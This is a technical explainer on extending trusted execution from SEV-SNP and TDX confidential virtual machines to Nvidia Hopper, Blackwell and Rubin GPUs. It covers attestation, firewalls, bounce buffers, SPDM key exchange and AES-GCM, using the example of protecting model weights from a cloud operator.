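# Extending trusted execution from host CPUs to GPUs over PCIe

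## Confidential virtual machines and why a GPU starts outside them

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. Disk and network encryption protect data in storage and in transit, but a processor ordinarily needs its data in readable form, and anyone who administers the machine can then read it too. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area whose code and data the rest of the machine can neither read nor alter, and whose state the hardware can prove to outsiders. AMD and Intel build TEEs into their server CPUs. Nvidia added one to its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in modern AI, with the Hopper generation and kept it in the next, Blackwell.

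Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs requires an Intel CPU with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or an AMD CPU with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). For AMD, Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the SEV-SNP version, which also protects memory against tampering.

Suppose a company has trained a language model and wants to run it on a rented server with one such GPU. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has the model. The company does not trust the operator, meaning the firm that owns the server and everyone with administrative access to it, so the company wants the GPU to compute with the weights while the operator never holds a readable copy.

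### What the operator of an ordinary server can reach

The company rents a virtual machine, and the operator runs the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory and registers. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP*, cloud providers address this with background checks and access audits, which don't change what the hypervisor is technically able to do. An administrator could copy the weights out of memory without leaving any sign inside the virtual machine.

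The GPU opens further routes of attack. It is a separate device attached to the CPU by PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards. It uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write system memory without the CPU handling each transfer. A unit called the IOMMU translates the addresses in those transfers and limits the memory each device may reach. On a shared server, this keeps one tenant's GPU out of another tenant's memory, but it does not protect against the operator, whose hypervisor fills in the IOMMU's tables and can change them. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists reconfiguring the IOMMU among the attacker's abilities.

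The PCIe link is also exposed. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analysers, which sit between a host and a device and record everything that crosses the connector, are common laboratory instruments.

### How SEV-SNP and TDX protect a virtual machine

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a virtual machine that the CPU's TEE protects from the hypervisor and the operator. The two host TEEs relevant here, SEV-SNP and TDX, both encrypt memory and record who owns each piece of it.

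On an AMD server, a small separate processor on the CPU die generates a random key for each CVM and loads it into the memory controller over a path the hypervisor cannot access. Data stay unencrypted in the CPU's registers and caches. The memory controller encrypts data when writing them to the memory chips and decrypts them when reading them back, so a hypervisor that reads the CVM's memory gets ciphertext.

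Encryption does not stop the hypervisor from changing which memory a CVM reads. The hypervisor still manages the page tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical locations, so it could put a different page behind an address, or restore an old copy of the ciphertext, and the CVM would carry on with wrong or stale data. AMD guards against this with the reverse map table, which holds one 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory (about 4 gigabytes of table for a terabyte). Each entry records the page's owner, the guest address at which the page should appear, and whether the CVM has accepted it. The hypervisor can assign pages, but each assignment clears the acceptance mark, and only the CVM can set it again. If the hypervisor swaps the page behind an address already in use, the next access raises a fault. A correctly written guest stops there, since accepting the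 new page would defeat the check. As Asad and colleagues summarize the guarantee, a CVM that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote or an exception.

Intel gives more of this work to software. The TDX module, a program that Intel signs, runs in its own CPU mode and in memory that neither the hypervisor nor any device can access. The hypervisor has to call the module to create a CVM or assign a page to one. Intel's TDX white paper describes two sets of page tables for each CVM. The module controls the secure set, which covers private memory, and the other set covers memory that the CVM shares with the outside. The module also tracks physical pages so that a private page cannot belong to two CVMs or appear at two addresses in the same CVM. The hardware attaches an ownership mark to every 64-byte line of memory. Each CVM also has its own encryption key, which the memory system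 selects using a key number in the upper bits of the physical address. Software outside the protected mode cannot use the private key numbers.

A CVM must share some of its memory because the hypervisor still provides its disk and network. Its private pages are encrypted and closed to the hypervisor and devices, which can read and write only its shared pages. The CVM marks each page as private or shared, using a bit in its own page tables on AMD and the top bit of the guest address on Intel. The host TEE doesn't protect shared pages, so software in the CVM must encrypt anything secret before placing it there. It must also check whatever it reads back, because the operator may have written it.

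### What happens when a device tries to reach a private page

Suppose the company's CVM has decrypted the weights into private memory, and the GPU's driver instructs the GPU to fetch them as it would on any other server. On an AMD machine, the IOMMU translates the address, looks up the page in the reverse map table, finds that it belongs to a CVM and blocks the transfer. Even without this block, the GPU would receive ciphertext, because the memory controller picks the decryption key by the identity of the virtual machine whose code is running, and a device has no such identity.

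TDX keeps devices out by other means, which Intel (2026) sets out in a technical paper on memory protection. The two designs differ most in their treatment of writes:

| Access from outside the CVM | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor reads a private page | Gets ciphertext, or not even that where the newer "ciphertext hiding" feature is on | Gets a fixed pattern |
| Hypervisor writes to a private page | CPU raises a fault and blocks the write | A write of a full line goes through; the CVM's next read of it fails |
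| Device tries DMA to a private page | IOMMU blocks it | CPU aborts DMA that carries a private key number; a read with a shared one returns the fixed pattern |
| Device uses DMA on a shared page | Allowed | Allowed |

An outsider can thus still damage a TDX machine's private memory, but the CVM will not mistake the damaged data for its own.

Both designs need the rule on devices. Without it, a hypervisor that could not read the weights itself could program a card in the server to read or overwrite them. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists external devices among the things that SEV-SNP keeps out, along with the hypervisor and the firmware. But the rule applies to every device, so it blocks a genuine Nvidia GPU that the company has paid for as well as a card that an attacker has plugged in. The weights therefore stay in memory that no GPU can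 access.

### Attestation

So far the company has only the operator's word that SEV-SNP or TDX is switched on. Attestation provides a statement signed by the hardware instead. The company ships the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a key server it controls, which releases the key only to a CVM that has proved its identity through attestation. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes the same arrangement for a CVM's encrypted disk. The hypervisor loads the image from which a CVM starts, so that image is not secret and any secrets must be delivered afterwards.

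On AMD, the proof begins with a measurement, a cryptographic hash that AMD's security processor computes page by page while the hypervisor loads the starting image. Each step includes the previous result, so changing a single byte or the order in which the pages are loaded changes the final value. The running CVM then requests an attestation report, which contains the measurement, the CPU's firmware versions, some platform settings and 64 bytes that the CVM chooses. To tie the report to its current exchange with the key server, the CVM generates a key pair and uses those bytes for a hash of the public key together with a random number that the server has just sent.

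The security processor signs the report with a key unique to that chip. It derives the key from secrets fused into the silicon and from the firmware versions, so old firmware with known flaws cannot sign as if it were new. A certificate chain connects this key to AMD. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the individual chip.

The company's key server acts as the verifier. It checks the chain against its own stored copy of AMD's root certificate, confirms that AMD has not revoked anything in the chain, and verifies the signature on the report. A valid signature proves only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report, so the server also checks the contents. The measurement has to match a value that the company computed in advance, which requires a software build that anyone can reproduce byte for byte. Debugging has to be off, since a CVM in debug mode is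 open to inspection, and the firmware has to be recent enough. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the public key named in the report, so that only that CVM can decrypt it.

Intel's version works similarly but adds a step. The TDX module collects the measurements, and the CPU puts them in a report that only software on the same machine can check. A small Intel-signed program, itself running in a TEE, checks that report and converts it into a signed "quote" with certificates leading back to Intel. TDX also gives each CVM registers for recording code loaded later, whereas AMD's launch measurement covers only the starting image.

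A measurement identifies software, but it does not show that the software is free of bugs or that nobody has broken into it since it started. The CPU's report also does not cover the device at the other end of the PCIe link, so the company needs a second report, which the GPU signs with a key rooted in its own silicon.

### Who the attacker is

Security claims of this kind mean little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes the threat model that Linux developers use for both AMD and Intel machines. The new attacker is a "potentially misbehaving host". The paper adds that this does not require assuming the operator is malicious. The host's software is large and offers many points of attack, so a CVM is safer if that software is outside its trusted computing base, the set of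 components that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. The attacker controls everything the CVM exchanges with its devices, and every image the host loads into the CVM is untrusted until attestation has established where it came from.

The threat model for Nvidia's confidential mode includes this attacker and adds further capabilities. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100, a Hopper GPU, assumes an adversary who can watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU. The adversary can also load other firmware onto the GPU, move it from one CVM to another or pull it out of its slot. In the company's case, an operator with full control of the hypervisor and a recording device on the PCIe link is therefore in scope.

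No vendor promises to prevent denial of service. The operator can refuse to schedule the CVM, withhold memory or cut the power. The company would lose its service, but its weights would not be exposed, because the keys that protect the CVM's and the GPU's memory are temporary and disappear when the machine shuts down. The vendors also exclude some side-channel attacks from their protections. In these attacks, an attacker infers secrets from timing or memory access patterns.

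The threat models cover only some physical attacks. Nvidia's stated goals include preventing interposers, devices inserted between two components to observe or change the signals, from leaking data on the PCIe link or the memory bus. The CPU maker is responsible for the host's memory bus, however, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* excludes attacks on the data buses of a running system. Asad and colleagues point out that the same firm usually operates the hypervisor and owns the hardware, so SEV-SNP's threat model distrusts the firm as operator but trusts it as owner. This is a concern for the company with the secret weights, because the firm's administrators may also have physical access to the servers.

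### Why a GPU is different from a disk

CVMs have used untrusted devices from the start. Software in the CVM encrypts files bound for the disk and messages bound for the network card, and places only the ciphertext in shared memory for the device to read. The disk can store ciphertext and the network card can send it without the key, so even an operator who owns the disk can learn only the size and timing of its transfers.

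An ordinary GPU can store encrypted weights but cannot run the model with them. It has to multiply the weights with other numbers, and Gu and colleagues note that this ultimately requires code and data to be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory. If the company also sent the GPU the key, the confidentiality of the weights would depend on what else could read that memory and on whether the device was a real GPU. The GPU therefore has to join the trusted computing base, which means it has to prove its identity and firmware, hold keys, and block the host's access to its memory.

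Gu and colleagues trace work on GPU trusted execution to two early research systems that preceded Nvidia's product. Graviton (2018) proposed changes to the GPU's command processor, but its designers could test them only in emulation because Nvidia's hardware was closed to them. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU, and did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. Nvidia's Hopper was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing built in.

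Even a trustworthy GPU is still blocked from accessing the CVM's private memory, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two ways around this. The first keeps the block in place and sends all traffic through shared memory, where the CVM puts encrypted data for the GPU to fetch and decrypt. The second lets a GPU that has proved its identity use DMA directly on private memory, over a PCIe link that the hardware encrypts. Direct access needs support in both the CPU and the GPU. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO, and Intel calls its version TDX Connect.

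## What the GPU protects by itself in confidential mode

In confidential mode, the GPU's hardware and firmware prevent the host from accessing the plaintext weights in GPU memory. They form a TEE separate from the one that SEV-SNP or TDX provides on the CPU.

Nvidia took the idea from film playback. Its GPUs already had a protected area of memory for decrypted video frames. Any engine that read from this area faulted if it then tried to write anywhere else, except for a secured display engine that sent the picture to the screen. Nvidia reused the approach in a prototype on the A100, a GPU from the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, and tested it with Microsoft cloud customers. Microsoft calls the feature Ampere Protected Memory. When the GPU started in this mode, it set aside a region of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that share a package with the processor.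 Only a security microcontroller called SEC2 could both read the region and write outside it, and it encrypted whatever it wrote there.

The prototype kept data secret but not code, and it did not protect the integrity of either, so an attacker could still have made the GPU compute wrong answers. Closing those gaps required new hardware, which Nvidia added late in the H100's development.

### The protected region and the firewall

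On an H100 in confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region (CPR). The host can freely read and write the small part that stays outside the region.

The host normally accesses a GPU's registers and memory through address ranges set by base address registers (BARs). On an ordinary server, an administrator could use these ranges to copy the weights straight out of GPU memory. In confidential mode, a PCIe firewall blocks the host's access to the CPR and to most of the control registers. Nvidia calls the part that blocks register access the BAR0 decoupler, after the address range that maps the registers. It leaves a limited set readable so the operator can still manage the card. A second firewall keeps other GPUs from accessing the CPR over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

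The GPU also has to stop its own engines from moving unencrypted data out of the compute protected region (CPR). Once a compute engine has accessed the CPR, the hardware raises a fault if that engine tries to access memory outside it. Of the engines available to user programs, only the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, can transfer data across the CPR boundary. They encrypt data leaving the CPR, and decrypt and check data entering it.

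Servers have other routes to a GPU besides PCIe. Technicians can log in to a small management computer on the motherboard, which has its own network connection and can query every device in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block any such route to tenant data and limit the rest to anonymous information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables the standard JTAG debugging port. It disables the GPU's performance counters too, because counts of the chip's activity could reveal what a program is doing.

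### Whether the GPU encrypts its memory

A firewall cannot stop someone who reads the memory chips directly, and Hopper does not encrypt its HBM. Nvidia considers the HBM safe from common physical tools such as interposers because it sits on the GPU's package. Gu and colleagues exclude more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the package to probe the HBM, from the threat model. They expect such an attack to be difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

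One passage by Nertney and Mandakolathur suggests that GPU memory is encrypted, because it mentions keys used "to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". But the passage is about what happens to keys at shutdown, and it covers the CPU and two generations of GPU together. Their paper describes no mechanism for encrypting HBM, so the passage is weak evidence against the more specific account of Hopper.

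According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the Blackwell-based RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory chips. The entry for the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU with HBM, lists no such encryption. This fits the reasoning behind Hopper, which encrypts data only where an attacker could reach the wires. It suggests that the B200 also leaves its HBM unencrypted, though NVIDIA does not state this outright.

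### The engines and what is known about them

Nvidia's diagrams name the engines that run confidential mode but leave much of their work unexplained. Gu and colleagues, who are at IBM Research and Ohio State University, therefore reconstructed the design from outside. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers to see which engine each operation went to, and used modified libraries to observe the closed-source software indirectly. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents. The firmware inside the GPU stayed closed to them, so some roles are better established than others:

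| Engine | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Boots first, then checks the GSP's first firmware image | Driver code and a forum post by an Nvidia engineer |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Runs the GPU's control software and agrees on keys with the driver | Driver code and observation of the driver |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Verifies signed commands and wipes freed memory | Observation of the driver |
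| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Creates the CPR, switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report | Inference, mainly from patents |
| Copy engines | Encrypt data leaving the CPR, decrypt and check data entering it | Nvidia's documents; the researchers also saw the keys in the driver |

The inferred role of SEC2 is the least certain. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's engineers said the FSP sets up confidential mode and handles attestation, but the patents assign both tasks to SEC2. Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia moved functions from one engine to the other during development. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both engines are inside the trusted boundary. That holds for a customer who trusts the whole GPU, but an auditor examining the firmware that creates the CPR would still need to know which engine runs it.

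SEC2 also appears to have changed since the Ampere prototype, where it encrypted everything that left the protected memory. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found keys for traffic from the driver to SEC2 but none for traffic from SEC2 to the driver. They describe SEC2 as able to verify and decrypt but not encrypt, and found no explanation for the limit.

### From reset to ready

The operator turns on confidential mode by setting a bit in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, either from the host or through the management computer. The new setting takes effect only after a reset, which also wipes the GPU's memory and registers. Switching the mode off while the company's model was running would therefore erase the weights before the operator could access the memory.

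The GPU then starts the FSP, the GSP and SEC2 in that fixed order, and each stage accepts only firmware with a valid signature from Nvidia. The FSP's boot ROM, code built permanently into the chip, checks the FSP's firmware. On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks it first.

The GSP's firmware takes a longer route, because Nvidia ships it with the driver, and the driver runs in the CVM:

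1. The driver places two firmware images in shared memory, where the host could alter them. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
2. The FSP copies the first image and verifies the signature before the image can run. Because the FSP checks its own copy, the host gains nothing by changing the one in shared memory afterwards.
3. The first image copies the second, the GSP's main control program, into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.

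Hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Gu and colleagues found driver code that can start Blackwell's GSP through SEC2 instead of the FSP.

Next, the driver and the GSP open a session using SPDM, the standard by which a device proves its identity and agrees on keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to compute the same secret without sending it across the link, then derive the keys for all later traffic from that secret.

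Attestation follows, and the driver rejects the company's workloads until the attestation software, or the user, sets a "ready" bit. In an operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) warns against clearing the bit, because the driver then fails to load and only a reset of the whole virtual machine will recover it. Software in the CVM could set the bit without having checked anything, so the company's key server should request the attestation report itself before it releases the key to the weights.

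The GPU also erases data left by programs and sessions. When a program frees memory, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite it with zeros, and SEC2 verifies the signatures before executing the commands. At the end of a session, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again. The GPU does not allow a second SPDM session without this reset, so an operator cannot move it from one CVM to another without wiping it first. The driver normally shuts down an idle GPU, which would destroy the session keys and make a reset necessary before the next session. Nvidia's guide therefore instructs customers to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded.

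### The GPU's identity and its attestation report

The attestation report has to show that the device at the other end of the link is a genuine Nvidia GPU in the expected state. Proof of the GPU's identity starts with a unique Device Identity Key, which Nvidia burns into each GPU at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. Gu and colleagues write that only SEC2 can access the key, but they also link its certificate to the GSP's boot ROM, so it is unclear from their account which engine uses it.

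The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it derives by combining its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware. The identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. A verifier can follow the signatures from there to Nvidia through five certificates:

| Certificate | What it establishes | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The public key for checking reports | GPU |
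| Device identity | That this is a particular, genuine GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that signed the device's certificate | Driver |
| Model | The next link towards the root | Driver |
| Root | Nvidia's own authority, which signs itself | Driver, replaced by the verifier's local copy |

The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false root along with a false certificate chain. It also queries an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

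If the chain is sound, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report contains 64 measurement records. Each holds a cryptographic hash of a component (such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting), its size, and the type of measurement. The GPU stores the measurements in hardware that lets firmware add to a record but not overwrite it, so a component that has already been measured cannot erase its measurement.

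The verifier compares the hashes with reference values from Nvidia. A separate block in the report identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads a file of reference values for each version and checks the files' signatures and certificates before using them. If any hash does not match the values that the files allow, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

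The records cover only part of the GPU's state. Nvidia's engineers decided that hashing every register and all the memory would be impractical, partly because nobody could prepare reference values for so many possible states. They chose registers that matter most for security and that show whether confidential mode is fully set up. The GPU also records security events and user policies, for which Nvidia cannot publish a single correct value, so the CVM must interpret them itself.

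A successful comparison shows that the GPU matches what Nvidia expects. It gives no independent assurance about the firmware, because Nvidia burns in the identity key, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. The company using the GPU also needs the CPU's report to confirm that the software talking to the GPU is its own CVM.

### What the host can still read

Gu and colleagues tested how well the firewall hides the GPU's registers. They took the position of an attacker on the host and wrote a program that reads the H100's whole BAR0 window, 16 megabytes in steps of four bytes. They ran it with confidential mode off and on, which took about 4.2 million reads each time, and sorted the results:

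| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall cut the number of fields that returned a value to the host from about 333,000 to 1,042. But the figure of 99.78% is not the share of registers that the firewall hides, because four fifths of the addresses returned only errors even with the mode off. A zero may mean that the firewall is hiding a register, that the address has no register, or that the register contains zero. Gu and colleagues note that this ambiguity makes it harder for an attacker to work out what is there.

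The scan does not show whether the remaining 1,042 fields are harmless. Nvidia leaves some registers readable on purpose but does not publish what each one does, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain these fields and why the operator needs them. The program also only read from the window, so a register that returned zero might still accept a write, which could threaten the integrity of the computation even if it revealed nothing. The measurements come from an H100 with one VBIOS version, so they may not hold for other firmware or for Blackwell.

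### One GPU, eight GPUs and developer mode

In the simplest arrangement, a CVM has one whole GPU to itself. Nvidia does not support Multi-Instance GPU, its feature for dividing one GPU among several users, in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues cite studies in which an attacker exploited the GPU's caches or flaws in the separation between its users, and such attacks typically require direct access to the victim's GPU. Because the CVM doesn't share its GPU, an attacker would first have to break into the company's CVM to get that access.

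Large models often need more memory than one GPU has. Nvidia's multi-GPU modes differ mainly in how they treat the traffic between GPUs:

| Mode | GPUs in one CVM | CPU-GPU traffic | GPU-GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU, Hopper or Blackwell | One | Encrypted | None |
| Protected PCIe, Hopper | Eight, with four NVSwitches | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Multi-GPU, Blackwell | Up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted |

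In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, one CVM receives all eight GPUs in the server and the four NVSwitches, the chips that route NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* explains that the mode reserves the switches for that CVM, so another tenant cannot use them to reach its data. NVIDIA says attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. But the data cross NVLink in plaintext, because NVIDIA gave up encryption there to improve performance.

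If the company splits its model across eight Hopper GPUs, someone who could tap the links or switches might read or change the data that the GPUs exchange. This data would include intermediate results and, depending on how the software divides the model, possibly some of the weights. Nvidia's firewalls keep software out of this traffic, but the company would have to trust the operator not to tamper with the hardware, which is a weaker guarantee than it gets with a single H100.

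Blackwell closes this gap with encryption hardware in NVLink, but software support came later than the design. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, while Nvidia's release notes from the same month still listed support for only one B200 per CVM. A user in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. Nvidia now lists support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 server platforms.

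Developer mode keeps the encryption on but reopens the performance counters so that programmers can find out why their code is slow. Nvidia's release notes list as a known issue that a GPU started in this mode already has its ready bit set, and the driver accepts work without attestation. A verifier would detect this, because the report identifies the mode and attestation fails. An operator could therefore run a customer's work with the counters open if the customer's software skips the check, but not if the customer's key server requires a valid report.

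### Rack-scale Rubin systems

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends the protected area from a server to a whole rack. Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 at CES in 2026 and describes it as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. It promises to protect the GPUs' execution, memory and register states. The Vera CPUs are Nvidia's own, so the customer would rely on one vendor for both the host processor and the GPU. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, but Nvidia does not specify on its product page whether that includes the connection between a GPU and its HBM.

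Nvidia also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a customer such as an AI lab controls a dedicated machine without placing its work in a CVM. Nvidia's documentation puts the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary, but the customer's own host software and administrators are inside it. The lab would be protected from the firm that houses the machine, but not from a rogue administrator on its own staff.

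## Bounce buffers: encrypted copies through shared memory

The company's weights have to cross shared memory, which the operator can read, to get from the CVM's private memory to the GPU's protected region. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the CVM, encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in a staging area in shared memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU then fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it.

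### One block of weights from the CVM to the GPU

The program that loads the model uses CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running general programs on GPUs. It asks CUDA to copy the weights to GPU memory with the same call that it would use on any other server. Yang, Sonji and Jog, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, break the copy into five steps, based on their tests of an H100 with Intel TDX:

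1. The block of weights starts in private memory, where software in the CVM can read it.
2. The driver encrypts the block with AES-GCM, a standard cipher with a built-in check for tampering, using a key that it shares with the GPU.
3. The driver copies the ciphertext into the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU's copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe by DMA.
5. The copy engine checks the ciphertext for changes, decrypts it and stores the plaintext in the compute protected region (CPR).

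The operator can watch the third step in shared memory and the fourth with an interposer on the link, but sees the same ciphertext in both places.

To make a bounce buffer, the driver converts some of the CVM's private pages into shared ones with the Linux function `set_memory_decrypted`. The name can mislead because, although the function turns off the CPU's own memory encryption for those pages, the driver fills them with data it has already encrypted under a different key.

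The CPU encrypts in software. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the driver uses the OpenSSL cryptography library with the CPU's built-in AES instructions. The GPU has dedicated hardware for encryption, according to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *UVM in confidential computing mode*.

A large transfer goes through the bounce buffer in pieces. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption routine while a GPU sent 8.25 GiB to a CVM. The calls covered 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If uploads use pieces of the same size, 100 GB of weights would need about 190,000 of them, each encrypted and checked separately.

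Results come back by the reverse route. The copy engine encrypts them as they leave the CPR and writes the ciphertext to the bounce buffer, and the driver decrypts it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the H100 study by IBM and Ohio State, observed some of these transfers in the driver, which copied the ciphertext into private memory before decrypting it. This order is safer because the host can change shared memory at any moment and could otherwise alter the data between the check and the decryption.

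On an ordinary server, a program can "pin" part of the CPU's memory so that the GPU can read it without an extra copy. A GPU in confidential mode cannot read private pages, even if they are pinned. Yang and colleagues found that pinned and ordinary memory transferred at almost the same speed in this mode, and concluded that the driver handles pinned memory by moving encrypted pages on demand. NVIDIA also rules out certain copies into the specially arranged arrays that GPUs use for images, because the driver might have to rearrange the data during the encrypted copy.

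Cloud providers already run this design commercially. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, a joint Intel and Nvidia post by Ferron-Jones and Middleton, names Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle as users and lists the H100, H200, B200 and B300 among the supported GPUs. Gu and colleagues note that, as of Nvidia's driver version 590, bounce buffers were still the only way to move data between a CVM and a Hopper or Blackwell GPU.

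### How the driver and the GPU agree on keys

The driver and the GPU agree on their keys in the SPDM session that the driver opens with the GPU System Processor (GSP) at start-up. In its simplest form, the session's Diffie-Hellman exchange works with powers of a public number *g*, calculated modulo a large prime:

1. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ*.
2. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *gᵇ*.
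3. The driver raises *gᵇ* to the power *a*, and the GPU raises *gᵃ* to the power *b*. Both get *gᵃᵇ*.

Someone who records *gᵃ* and *gᵇ* has no practical way to compute *gᵃᵇ* from them. Modern systems usually do the same thing with points on an elliptic curve, which allows shorter keys.

The exchange alone does not stop an operator who intercepts the messages and runs one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign the exchange with a key that its certificates cover. To impersonate the GPU, the operator would need the private key of a genuine one.

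The shared result gives both sides a master secret, from which each derives the same working keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 of these keys on the H100:

| Engine | Keys | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Remote procedure calls, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, one key for each of two types | 2 |
| SEC2 | An encryption key and a signing key each for user programs, kernel drivers and memory scrubbing | 6 |
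| Eight copy engines | For each engine, one key per direction for user mode and the same for kernel mode (8 × 2 × 2) | 32 |

Separate keys for each direction prevent the operator from sending the driver's own message back to it as if it came from the GPU. Applications and the CUDA library run in user mode, while the operating system and its drivers run in kernel mode. The company's program uses the user-mode keys, so a fault that exposed them would not expose the kernel drivers' traffic.

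SEC2's signing keys are for HMAC, a hash that only someone with the key can compute. An HMAC shows that a command came from someone with the key and that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't encrypt the command.

The driver keeps its copies of all these keys in the CVM's private memory, so the link's secrecy depends on both the host TEE and the GPU.

### How AES-GCM catches changed and repeated data

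AES by itself scrambles one 16-byte block under a key *K*. AES-GCM uses it to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the data by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕). Each message has an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit value that must be new every time. For the *i*-th block of plaintext *P*, the ciphertext *C* is:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(IV, i + 1)

The receiver generates the same stream and applies XOR again, which restores the plaintext.

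This kind of encryption does not detect tampering. If the operator flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the danger as silent errors with no predictable outcome, but an attacker who knew the layout of the data could choose which bits to change.

AES-GCM therefore adds an authentication tag. It treats the *n* ciphertext blocks as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates the polynomial at a secret point *H*, and hides the result with another piece of the stream:

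T = (C₁·Hⁿ⁺¹ + C₂·Hⁿ + … + Cₙ·H² + L·H) ⊕ AES_K(IV, 1)

Here *H* is the encryption of an all-zero block under *K*, *L* records the length of the message, and the arithmetic is in a finite field with 2¹²⁸ elements. Changing any block changes the sum by an amount that the attacker cannot predict without *H*. The receiver computes its own tag and rejects the message if it differs from the tag that was sent.

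The security of these encrypted copies depends on never using an IV twice with the same key. If the driver reused one, both plaintexts would be encrypted with the same keystream, which would cancel out when the ciphertexts were XORed: C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′. An operator who knew one plaintext, perhaps from a public file, could recover the other. Reuse can also reveal *H*, which weakens the tag.

Nvidia avoids reusing an IV by making it a counter. The driver and the GPU each keep their own count of messages and increase it after every encryption or decryption. These counters also defeat replay attacks, in which the operator records a valid message and sends it again.

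Suppose the driver sends the weights in numbered messages and the operator keeps a copy of message 7. When message 7 first arrives, the GPU's counter is also at 7, so the tag matches and both sides move on to 8. The operator then puts the copy in the bounce buffer in place of message 8. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, the receiver uses its own counter and ignores any IV that comes with the message. The GPU therefore computes a tag with IV 8, which doesn't match the copy's tag, computed with IV 7, and rejects the message.

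The same check catches missing and reordered messages. If the operator withholds message 8 and delivers message 9, the GPU tests message 9 with IV 8 and the tag check fails. The operator can halt the transfer this way, which is denial of service, but cannot make the GPU accept an old block of weights as a new one. Messages recorded in an earlier session also fail, because each session has new keys.

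### When counters and keys run out

Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2⁹⁶ − 1 IVs for each key. A sender encrypting a billion messages a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to use them all. Yet NVIDIA warned in its August 2025 release notes that IV exhaustion will crash applications in Protected PCIe mode, the eight-GPU arrangement for Hopper.

The likely explanation is that only some of the 96 bits are used to count messages. The notes call the IV "deterministic". The US standard for AES-GCM uses that term for an IV that combines a counter with a fixed part identifying the sender. This would also explain how the copy engines avoid reusing IVs. Gu and colleagues found that all channels on a copy engine share the same keys but keep separate counts, which is safe only if another part of the IV differs between channels.

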